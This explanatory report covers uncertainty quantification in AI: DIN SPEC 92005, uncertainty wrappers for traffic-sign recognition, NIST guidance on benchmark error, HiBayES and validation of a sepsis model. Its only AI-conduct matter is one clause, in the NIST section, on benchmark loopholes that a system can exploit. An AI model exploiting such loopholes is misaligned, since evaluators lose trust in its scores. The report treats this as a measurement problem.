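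The order needn't affect the framework's guidance on uncertainty, because the subcategories on knowledge limits, test conditions, unmeasured risks and safe failure don't mention any of the subjects on the list. The Playbook's advice to break down results by race, age, gender and other characteristics is less certain to remain intact, because NIST might count it as a reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. If NIST removed the advice, organisations could still test by group, and they would still have a statistical reason to do so. The bank's overall default rate of 3.5%, for example, could combine 2% in one region with 8% in another, and the overall confidence interval would not show the difference.

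## Technical standards for uncertainty: DIN SPEC 92005 and ISO/IEC TS 25223

NIST asks organisations to report uncertainty but mostly leaves the methods to them. Two technical documents cover the methods in more detail. DIN SPEC 92005, from the German standards institute DIN, covers uncertainty quantification in machine learning. DIN Media's *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024) lists it as a free 46-page document dated March 2024. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are still developing ISO/IEC TS 25223 on the same subject, with a broader scope that includes AI systems generally and all stages of their lifecycle.

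Both documents deal largely with uncertainty in a running system's outputs, such as the chance that a car has misread a particular traffic sign in heavy rain.

### The gap in existing standards

The German company IABG initiated the DIN specification, and a consortium of organisations wrote it. *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, the British standards body BSI's notice of the proposed international version, lists nine related documents on subjects such as risk management, robustness and functional safety. It justifies adding a tenth on the grounds that the others don't consider uncertainty quantification in detail. IABG sells AI testing, so it has some interest in finding a gap, but the claim is plausible given what the other documents are for.

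ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, provides guidance on adapting ISO's general approach to risk management to AI. In this approach, an organisation identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats its risks. A carmaker could use the guidance to conclude that misread speed limits are a serious risk, but the guidance does not include a method for estimating the chance that a given reading is wrong.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview, and Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of sampling. Such a proof might show that no change in brightness of up to 5% alters the network's answer for a given image. A network can be robust in this sense and still be dangerously wrong, for example if it reads a muddy "30" speed-limit sign as "80" at every brightness. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in mid-2026, when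 ISO listed it at the close-of-voting stage.

Another reason for a separate document is that "uncertainty" has more than one meaning. DIN lists an international guide to measurement uncertainty among the specification's references. In that guide, uncertainty is the spread of values that a measured quantity could reasonably have, such as a length of 40 cm give or take 2 mm. Some AI engineers use the same word for the probability that an answer is wrong. A buyer who asks two suppliers for "the uncertainty" could therefore get two numbers that measure different things.

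### Twelve requirement clauses

The contents list in DIN's *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024) has twelve clauses of requirements and recommendations, which take up only three or four pages. They follow subjects rather than lifecycle stages. The table groups them and places them at the stages where a team building a sign recogniser would most likely need them:

| Subject of the clauses | What it could mean for a sign recogniser | Stage |
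|---|---|---|
| System dependencies | What the rest of the car needs from the estimate, and how fast | Planning |
| Sources and factors | What could cause errors: too few examples of a sign, rain, a dirty lens | Planning, data collection |
| Situation awareness | An estimate for this image instead of an average for all images | Building |
| Separation of concerns, agnosticism | A separate component makes the estimate and works with any recogniser | Building |
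| Statistical confidence | How sure the team is that the estimate isn't too low | Testing |
| Calibration, overconfidence | Whether images with a stated 5% chance of error are wrong more often than that | Testing, monitoring |
| Understandable results and method | Whether an engineer can see why an estimate is high | Building, testing, monitoring |
| System integration | What the car does with the estimate | Deployment, operation |

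Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005* refers to Michael Kläs and Anna Maria Vollmer's 2018 classification of the sources of uncertainty. Fraunhofer IESE is a German research institute, and Kläs was deputy chairman of the group that developed the specification. The classification has three parts: model fit, which is how well the model performs in general; input quality, which is the effect of conditions such as rain on a particular image; and scope compliance, which is whether the system is operating where its makers intended.

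Dividing uncertainty into model fit, input quality and scope compliance is more useful to a project team than dividing it into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which DIN SPEC 92005 covers in an informative annex. If model fit is the problem, the team can improve the model. If input quality is poor, it might add a second camera or a lens wiper. If scope compliance is poor, it can stop the car from using the recogniser on roads it wasn't built for.

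Separation of concerns means that one component gives the answer and an independent component estimates its uncertainty. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) compares this with having the model assess itself. A common form of self-assessment is to train several neural networks and measure how much they disagree, but this takes a lot of computing power and gives no statistical guarantee. An independent component also suits a carmaker that buys a finished recogniser and can't modify it internally.

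The specification has separate clauses on calibration and overconfidence. One reason to separate them is that overconfidence and underconfidence can have very different consequences. *Introduction to Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, an article by Kulaga for IABG, gives the example of a car park that reads number plates and issues a paper ticket when the reading is uncertain. If the system is underconfident, some drivers get a ticket they didn't need. If it is overconfident, it accepts misread plates and causes trouble at the exit. When a car misreads a road sign, overconfidence can cause an accident.

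### A traffic-sign recogniser in the rain

One of the specification's worked use cases is traffic-sign recognition with an uncertainty wrapper. The wrapper is a separate component that treats the model as a black box and uses information about the operating conditions to estimate the chance that the model's answer is wrong. Fraunhofer IESE developed the method, and Gerber and colleagues describe its parts.

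A wrapper first measures factors that affect image quality. For example, a rain sensor might detect rain, and a small neural network might detect blur. A decision tree then sorts images into groups, called leaves, within which the recogniser has similar error rates. The tree might split the images by rain, then by blur, then by darkness. Engineers build the tree from one set of images with known answers, then run a second, separate set through it and count the recogniser's errors in each leaf. The second set has to represent the conditions in which the car will drive.

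Suppose 400 images in this second set fall into the leaf for blurred images in daytime rain, and the recogniser misreads 20 of them. The measured error rate is 5%. To allow for sampling error, a wrapper reports an upper bound at a chosen confidence level. With $k$ errors in $n$ images and confidence level $C$, one standard way to get the bound $u$ is to solve

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,u^{i}(1-u)^{n-i} = 1-C$$

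The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true error rate is $u$. For 20 errors in 400 images and 95% confidence, $u$ is about 7.2%. If the true rate were any higher, a result this good would turn up less than 5% of the time. With invented figures for the other leaves, the whole tree looks like this:

| Leaf | Images | Errors | Measured rate | Upper bound (95% confidence) |
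|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 4,000 | 8 | 0.2% | 0.36% |
| Rain, sharp image | 1,200 | 18 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Rain, blurred image, day | 400 | 20 | 5% | 7.2% |
| Rain, blurred image, night | 40 | 2 | 5% | 14.9% |

The last two leaves have the same measured rate, but the bound for night is twice as high because it is based on only 40 images. The measured 5% is an estimate of output uncertainty, and the gap between it and the bound reflects test-result uncertainty. A wrapper combines the two in one number that the car can use. More night-time images would probably lower the bound even if the recogniser didn't improve.

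The 95% confidence level applies to each leaf separately. With four leaves, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 19%, and a real tree may have many more leaves. The team can choose a higher confidence level, but this raises the bounds. At 99.9%, the bound for the daytime leaf rises from 7.2% to about 9.3%.

#### How the car uses the bound

Suppose the car is driving at 50 km/h in daytime rain and the recogniser reads a blurred sign as "80". The carmaker lets the car speed up only if the chance of a misreading is at most 5%. The measured error rate is just within this limit, but the bound of 7.2% is above it, so the car stays at 50 and waits for a clearer image. If the recogniser had read "30" instead, the car should probably slow down even at night, when the bound is 14.9%, because driving too slowly for a few hundred metres is usually less dangerous than driving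 too fast past a school. A single threshold for all signs would therefore be a poor choice.

The car also gets several images of the same sign as it approaches. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) developed a version of the wrapper for this situation in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. The bounds for separate images can be multiplied only if the errors are independent. In that case, three images that each have a 7.2% chance of error would have less than a 0.04% chance of all being wrong. But the same rain and dirt on the lens affect all three images, and if mud hides part of the sign, the recogniser could easily make the same mistake three times.

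Someone also has to choose the 5%. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila et al., 2022) proposes a five-step process for this kind of problem. A team collects its requirements, turns them into measurable criteria, chooses a method of estimating uncertainty, plans the tests and runs them. If the tests fail, the team changes the method or the tests. In one example, a model inspects products in a factory and passes uncertain cases to a person, and fewer than one in 10,000 products may leave with a defect. That requirement is clear, but demonstrating it at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 shipped products without a single defect. Another example, that an automated vehicle should "contribute to defensive driving", is much harder to turn into a number.

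#### Limits of a simple tree

All images in a leaf get the same estimate, although some signs are harder to read than others. *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (2024) shows how large such differences can be, using a different method that bounds the probability of each classification. The experiment used ten signs from a German collection of traffic-sign photographs. After training on 1,000 images, the classifier could be trusted on at most one of the ten. After 10,000 images, it also identified two others confidently and correctly, but the bounds still gave no reliable answer for another. A wrapper for a car might therefore need the type of sign as a factor in its tree, which would leave fewer images in each leaf and raise the bounds.

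A decision tree's uncertainty estimate can also change abruptly at the threshold between two branches. In pedestrian detection, another use that Gerber and colleagues studied, the estimate could jump when a person's distance from the camera changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. This jump is statistically valid but makes little sense to an engineer, and a car at about that distance from the person could switch back and forth between two decisions.

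Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on simulated street scenes. All of them softened the jumps, but they were harder to interpret and took more computation. Random forests, which average many trees, looked most promising on the Brier score, although some components of the score got worse while others improved. Meeting the clause on understandable results therefore means accepting sharper jumps. An accident investigator can follow a single tree from "rain" to "blurred" to "night" in a minute, but would find an average of a hundred trees harder to follow.

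### Wrappers and conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also gives a statistical guarantee, but for a set of answers. For the blurred sign, it might produce {30, 80}, while a wrapper would give the answer "80" with at most a 7.2% chance of error.

In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods with each other and with a method built into the model. The wrapper gave the most reliable estimates of the chance that a single answer is wrong. This is hardly surprising, because Jöckel and colleagues acknowledge that conformal prediction wasn't designed to estimate that chance. They also belong to the institute that developed wrappers.

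For producing sets of answers, combining the methods worked better than using either alone, both at adapting the sets to the difficulty of the input and at maintaining coverage for particular kinds of case. This addresses the uneven coverage that ordinary conformal prediction allows.

Another difference is that the usual conformal guarantee averages over all the calibration sets a team might have collected, although the team has only one. If the team calibrated a predictor on the 40 night-time images with a target of 90%, the predictor's true coverage would typically be four or five percentage points above or below 90%, depending on which images the team happened to get. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa et al., 2025) proposes a guarantee for the single predictor that a team uses. A wrapper's confidence level already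 provides something similar.

For a car, the set may still be more useful in some cases, because the wrapper's 7.2% doesn't show what the sign could be if it isn't "80". With a set of {80, 100}, the car could drive at 80 with little risk, whereas {30, 80} is a good reason to slow down.

### Conditions outside the intended scope

The bounds in the tree hold only for conditions like those in the held-out images, so a wrapper also checks whether the car is still within its intended scope. Gerber and colleagues give the example of comparing the car's GPS position with the area the recogniser was built for. The wrapper then combines the chance that the car is outside its scope with the bound from the tree. Suppose that chance is 1%, and the carmaker cautiously assumes that every reading outside the scope is wrong. In the daytime leaf, the chance of an error would be at most 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.072,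 or about 8.1%.

This check catches only the boundaries that someone thought of. Suppose a city replaces 2% of its signs with illuminated ones and the recogniser misreads 40% of them. The GPS position is still correct and the weather is dry, so the wrapper reports its lowest bound, 0.36%, even for the new signs. The true error rate in dry conditions is now about 1%, nearly three times that bound.

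A broken sensor can have the same effect. If the rain sensor fails and always reports dry weather, every rainy image gets the 0.36% bound. The team could test for this by disconnecting the sensor, which is the kind of stress test NIST's Playbook suggests.

According to the proposal for ISO/IEC TS 25223, training data often can't represent the whole intended domain of use. Sicking and colleagues point out that images have so many dimensions that it is hardly possible to tell whether a new image falls within the range of the training images. DIN SPEC 92005 has a section on out-of-distribution detection, which flags unusual inputs. This helps, but Lee found that how strongly an input is flagged can be a poor guide to the resulting damage.

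The carmaker also needs to keep checking the bounds against road data. It could have people label a random sample of images every month and count the errors in each leaf. A true error rate of 0.36% would produce three or four errors in 1,000 dry-weather readings, so 12 errors would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

### What a specification can enforce

DIN SPEC 92005 is voluntary. *AI at work* (2021) notes that DIN SPECs don't have the status of a standard, though they can serve as the basis for one. The consortium's member organisations developed and approved DIN SPEC 92005 themselves.

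The specification also doesn't set a limit on acceptable uncertainty. Its scope, reproduced in AI Standards Hub's *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), excludes the uncertainty criteria necessary for assistance systems and for safety functions such as detecting people in a hazardous area. The 5% limit for speeding up therefore has to come from the carmaker's own risk assessment or from vehicle safety rules. Leaving out the limit is reasonable for a document that also applies to medicine and finance, but a carmaker could estimate uncertainty very well and still accept far too much of it.

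A wrapper can be statistically correct but nearly useless. If the team put all 5,640 images from the example into a single leaf, the leaf would contain 48 errors, and the wrapper would report an upper bound of about 1.1% for every image, whether taken in sunshine or on a rainy night. That figure is a valid bound on the average error rate, but it would let the car speed up on a blurred "80" sign that the four-leaf tree would have rejected. The clause on situation awareness is the obvious defence, but how finely a wrapper should distinguish between situations is a matter of judgement.

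The specification can have more effect when someone else makes it binding. A carmaker could write into a contract that its supplier must calibrate on held-out images, state a confidence level and report the number of images behind every bound, all of which an auditor can check. This would improve on common practice, since Kulaga writes that developers often rely on uncalibrated scores from the model itself. Regulators can also refer to technical standards, as the EU does with its harmonised standards.

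The international version may have more influence, but it is far from finished. The project began on 6 August 2024, according to DIN's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, and belongs to a joint ISO and IEC working group on functional safety. ISO's project list from mid-2026 still had it at stage 20.00, the registration of a new project. IABG's *AI Assurance* describes the DIN specification as the foundation for the international version and expects the work to last until early 2028. The German government is funding Fraunhofer IESE's 30-month *UncertAInty* project to contribute to it.

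The proposed clauses follow the German document closely, with terminology first, then applications, methods and requirements, and annexes with use cases. The proposal also mentions a need for "objectively verifiable criteria" but doesn't specify whether these will include limits on uncertainty for safety functions or only rules for estimating it. The result will be a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

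By 2028, work on the standards will also have to address systems less like a sign recogniser. Rain and blur are easy to name and measure, and a sign has one correct reading. For a chatbot, it is much less obvious which factors belong in the decision tree, or what counts as an error in a page of advice.

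## NIST guidance on reporting error in AI test results

Buyers and regulators usually see a language model's test results in the form of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is normally the share the model gets right. The Measure function of NIST's risk framework calls for measures of uncertainty in test results but does not specify a method. NIST gave more detailed guidance in two documents from early 2026. AI 800-2 is a draft guide to running and reporting benchmark tests, and AI 800-3 is a statistical report on what a score means and how to calculate its error.

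Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a language model to answer its staff's questions about drug interactions. It writes 100 test questions, and a model gets 80 right. The 80% is only an estimate of the model's accuracy, partly because staff will ask thousands of other questions, and a different 100 could have been easier or harder. The model also generates its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Some of the questions may also be related. If ten are about the blood thinner warfarin, a model that has learned something false about warfarin could get all ten wrong.

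### The draft guide to benchmark testing

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released AI 800-2 as a draft on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems, and following it is voluntary. The draft has three stages:

1. **Define the objective and select benchmarks.** The pharmacy chain decides whether it wants to know how often the model is right on average or how bad its worst answers are.
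2. **Set up and run the test.** It fixes the wording of the prompts and the number of times the model answers each question, and checks the marking for bugs.
3. **Analyse and report the results.** It calculates the score and its uncertainty, shares the details and words its claims carefully.

The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and qualifying claims so that they don't generalise too far, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. The draft names two sources of variation that add together: the randomness in a model's answers and the selection of test questions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also quotes a warning that the analysis may not account for other factors, such as prompt format.

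The pharmacy chain could make the qualified claim that the model answered 80% of the chain's 100 questions correctly with a stated prompt and settings. The claim that "the model is 80% accurate on drug interactions" is broader than the test supports. NIST similarly distinguishes accuracy at answering maths problems, which a maths benchmark measures, from mathematical reasoning.

The comment period for AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version. In November, NIST opened comments on a separate draft about uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using AI, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Evaluators already cite AI 800-2. For example, NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, refers readers to it for tests of AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step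 tasks.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026. It distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

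The pharmacy chain mostly needs generalised accuracy, because its staff will ask questions that aren't on the test. Benchmark accuracy would be the right measure if the 100 questions covered all the drug combinations that the chain considers most dangerous. It would also be enough to check whether a software update had changed the model's performance on the same test.

The best estimate of both benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy may be 80%, but the errors differ. The uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes only from variation between runs, and the chain could make it as small as it wanted by asking each question more times. Generalised accuracy is also uncertain because the test used these questions instead of others, and repeating the same questions can't remove that uncertainty.

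#### Repeated runs of the same questions

Suppose the model answers each of the 100 questions ten times and gets 800 of the 1,000 answers right. It gets 70 questions right every time, 20 right five times out of ten, and 10 wrong every time.

The chain's 1,000 answers come from only 100 questions, each asked ten times. Once the model has got a question wrong nine times, a tenth wrong answer adds very little information about how it would do on other questions. An evaluator who still treats the 1,000 answers as independent would calculate a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/1000}$, or about 1.3 percentage points, and a 95% interval from 77.5% to 82.5%. If the chain requires an accuracy of 75%, the model would then seem to pass comfortably.

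Standard formulas for the two errors use the results for each question. With $n$ questions and $R$ runs of each, let $\bar x_j$ be the share of runs in which the model gets question $j$ right, $\bar x$ the average of these shares, and $s_j^2$ the variance of the results (1 for right, 0 for wrong) between runs of question $j$. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{s_j^2}{R}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{generalised}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\bar x_j-\bar x)^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

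For the pharmacy chain's test, these give standard errors of about 0.7 and 3.3 percentage points:

| Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1,000 answers treated as independent | 77.5% to 82.5% |
| Benchmark accuracy, ten runs per question | 78.5% to 81.5% |
| Generalised accuracy, ten runs per question | 73.5% to 86.5% |
| Generalised accuracy, one run per question | 72.1% to 87.9% |

The interval for generalised accuracy extends below 75%, so the test doesn't show that the model meets the chain's requirement. Treating the answers as independent gives an interval that is less than half as wide as it should be for generalised accuracy and too wide for benchmark accuracy.

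Increasing the number of runs from one to ten narrows the interval for generalised accuracy only slightly, and even unlimited runs would leave it at about 80% ± 6.4 points. To halve the interval's width, the chain would need about 400 questions. The chain should therefore spend most of its money on writing more questions, unless it particularly wants to know how consistent the model is.

The formulas still assume that the questions are unrelated. If the questions came in 20 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same group, the interval for generalised accuracy would be about one and a half times as wide, from roughly 70% to 90%.

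### A mixed model for benchmark results

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a way to estimate generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM). Here "model" means a statistical description of the test results, which separates how capable each language model is from how hard each question is. A basic version for several language models that answer the same questions several times is

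$$Y_{ijr} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_{ij}), \qquad \log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha + \beta_i + u_j, \qquad u_j \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

- $Y_{ijr}$ is the result when language model $i$ answers question $j$ for the $r$-th time, 1 if right and 0 if wrong.
- $p_{ij}$ is the probability that language model $i$ gets question $j$ right. "Bernoulli" means that each result is like the toss of a coin that lands on "right" with this probability.
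- $\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}$ is the log-odds of a right answer. It can take any value, positive or negative, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.
- $\alpha$ is the log-odds for a reference language model on a question of average difficulty.
- $\beta_i$ is how much better or worse language model $i$ is than the reference.
- $u_j$ is how much easier (positive) or harder (negative) question $j$ is than average.
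- $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the questions' difficulty. $N(0,\sigma^2)$ is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of zero and this variance.

A "mixed" model has both fixed and random effects. The term $\beta_i$ is a fixed effect because the evaluator wants to know about these particular language models, while the $u_j$ are random effects because the evaluator treats the questions as a sample from a larger population.

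For a language model with $\alpha+\beta_i = 2$, the probability of a right answer is 88% on a question of average difficulty, 50% on a hard question with $u_j=-2$, and 98% on an easy one with $u_j=2$. Generalised accuracy is the average of these probabilities over the bell curve of question difficulty. If $\sigma$ is 2, it is about 78%, which is lower than 88% because hard questions reduce the probability much more than easy ones raise it.

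Researchers use similar statistical models for other repeated tests. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models that answered yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, treating the research paper as the random effect. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives each prompt its own random effect because the experiment ran the same prompts repeatedly under different conditions.

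### Results from 22 language models

Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 leading language models. They used three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages).

On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracy estimates but different intervals. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, says that the usual calculation (the standard deviation of the results divided by $\sqrt n$) gave much wider intervals than necessary for benchmark accuracy, and valid but imprecise ones for generalised accuracy. Using several runs per question narrowed the interval, and the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) narrowed it further. Some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A buyer could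 then be confident that one model did better on these questions, but not that it would do better on similar ones.

The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. In the basic version above, question difficulty must follow a bell curve, and a question that is harder than average for one language model must be harder for all of them by the same amount in log-odds. A language model that is excellent at physics but poor at chemistry would violate the second assumption. NIST points out that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data, which is an advantage over simpler methods whose assumptions are unstated.

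The GLMM also estimates the difficulty of individual questions. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' results. A question that strong models keep failing is worth checking, since its answer key may be wrong.

Another use is to separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Some of the language models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. The models tended to get a given penguin question consistently right or consistently wrong, while their answers to the same fallacy question varied more from run to run, a difference the averages don't show.

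The study is a limited guide to real use. Benchmark writers rarely draw their questions at random from a well-defined population, so it can be hard to say which questions count as "similar". If the pharmacy chain's head office wrote its 100 questions, they may be more clearly worded than those that staff type while a customer is waiting. The test itself can also be faulty. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, notes that audits of widely used agent benchmarks often find unreliable marking, test questions that leaked into training data, loopholes that a system can exploit, and missing statistical tests.

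### HiBayES for tests with few data points

Tests of AI agents can cost hundreds of dollars per task, so an evaluator may have only a few results for each kind of task. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method from the UK AI Security Institute that is meant to work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Conventional methods such as t-tests usually need at least 20 to 30 per group, according to the paper.

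HiBayES uses the same kind of regression as the GLMM but adds more levels. It groups repeated attempts by task, tasks by subdomain, such as password cracking, and subdomains by domain, such as cybersecurity. The evaluator specifies this structure and a prior distribution, which describes what values are plausible before the test. The software combines the prior with the test results to produce a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is after the test. The evaluator can also compare structures by how well they would predict new results.

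The method copes with small samples through partial pooling, in which results on one kind of task inform the estimates for others. Suppose an agent has succeeded in 30% of its attempts at several kinds of hacking task and then succeeds in four out of five attempts at a new kind. Taken alone, the new result gives a success rate of 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 38% to 96%. In a simplified version of partial pooling, the evaluator might count the earlier evidence as 20 attempts with six successes. The estimate for the new task would then be (4 + 6)/(5 + 20), or 40%, with a 95% credible interval from 22% to 59%. (A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, if the prior and the rest of the model are right.)

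A full hierarchical model estimates from the data how much weight to give the earlier evidence. The model pools more when the agent does about equally well on all kinds of task than when its results vary widely. With only a few kinds of task, though, the choice of prior can matter a great deal.

Partial pooling can also understate the risk in a safety test. If the agent really is much better at the new kind of attack, the 40% estimate is far too low. An evaluator should therefore also report the unpooled result of four successes in five attempts, and probably run more attempts.

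The posterior distribution can inform decisions about thresholds. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a developer that becomes concerned when a model gets 25% of the answers on a dangerous-capability test right. Treating 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky would make little sense. In the hacking example, the probability that the agent's true success rate is above 25% is about 95%. A developer could decide before the test to add safeguards once this probability reaches 10%, for instance, but it would have to choose that cutoff itself because HiBayES doesn't provide one.

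### Average accuracy and consistency

Researchers at Princeton University objected to AI 800-2 that all these methods describe uncertainty about an average, while a user may care more about whether a system gives the same quality of answer every time. Suppose two models each score 80% on the pharmacy chain's questions. Model A always gets the same 80 questions right and the other 20 wrong, while model B has an 80% chance of being right on every question. If a randomly chosen question is asked four times, model A has an 80% chance of being right every time, and model B has a 41% chance. If the 20 questions model A gets wrong have something in common, the chain can send questions of that type to a pharmacist instead. It can't do this for model B, which is equally likely to be wrong on any question.

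The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers measured overall reliability by combining consistency, robustness and how well the agents could predict their own failures. They call the findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks. They also found that errors in an answer key can badly distort measures of reliability, because a confident, correct agent looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

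They want AI 800-2 to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, while the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also recommend reporting the severity of failures. An agent that returns a result in the wrong format and one that deletes a company's database would each count as one failure in an accuracy score.

More recent models show the same problem on much easier questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 short questions about things like counting objects in a picture or following simple instructions. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times. If it got question $j$ in a family right $c_j$ times, its consistency score for the family was

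$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Each fraction is the probability that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct. Multiplying the fractions gives the probability that all 16 drawn answers, four per question, are correct. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family has an accuracy of 96% on that family but a consistency score of only 33%.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% on consistency. The two leading models were almost equal on single tries:

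| Model | Single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% (±1.5) | 92.4% (±4.3) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% (±1.5) | 86.9% (±5.2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% (±2.6) | 63.0% (±7.6) |

If Astra's mistakes had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It did much better because it failed a few questions nearly every time and was very consistent on the rest, much like model A. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

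Kelly and colleagues calculated most of their intervals by bootstrapping whole families of questions, because questions within a family are related. They used a Wilson interval for the easier test of getting at least one of the 16 answers right, because most models scored 100% on it. For those models, the interval runs from 97.3% to 100%.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so the 85.8% shouldn't be taken as the models' reliability on everyday questions. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right. The requirement of 16 right answers is a choice, and a stricter one would give lower scores. A company should choose the number to suit its use. Single-try accuracy may be enough if a pharmacist checks every answer. But a rare failure matters much more if the model sends advice directly to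 patients, and the company then needs to know whether it can predict which questions will cause one.

### What developers would publish about uncertainty

NIST is also drafting templates for the documents that developers publish about their datasets and models. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out which fields are required, recommended or optional. It is a "zero draft", a proposal that NIST will submit to standards bodies for further development. Comments were due by 16 September 2026 (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation*, 2026).

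The default template for models has an optional field, "Evaluation Reliability Metrics and Results", for information about whether test results are stable and reproducible. This information "may include" uncertainty estimates such as confidence intervals. According to the accompanying guidance, it helps readers judge whether performance claims are stable enough to support a decision to deploy. Results from testing under distribution shift are also optional, and the test results themselves are only recommended. A developer could publish the pharmacy model's 80% score without an interval, or omit the score, and still conform to the template.

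Flexibility makes sense for some fields, since details of a dangerous-capability test could help an attacker. It is harder to justify for confidence intervals, because a developer that publishes a score already has the data to calculate the interval and would reveal little by adding it. NIST could require the interval whenever a developer publishes a score, just as the template already makes some fields conditional on others.

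The draft lets anyone write a profile that makes optional fields compulsory for a particular use. For example, a group of hospitals could require every supplier to report the number of questions, the number of runs and an interval for generalised accuracy.

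## Two clinical prediction models tested on new patients

A hospital that buys a prediction model usually sees test results from other hospitals, whose patients may differ from its own. External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a place or period that its developers didn't use. It gave much worse results than the original tests for a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals were already using, and for a set of experimental models for chronic kidney disease.

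### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records (unrelated to the privacy group EPIC), released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic built the model on about 405,000 patient encounters (visits or stays).

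Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals, who had 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In Michigan it was 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.64. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the alerts turned out like this:

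| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12% of its alerts were right (its positive predictive value), so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. Wong, Otles and colleagues also judged the calibration poor after plotting predicted risk against how often sepsis occurred.

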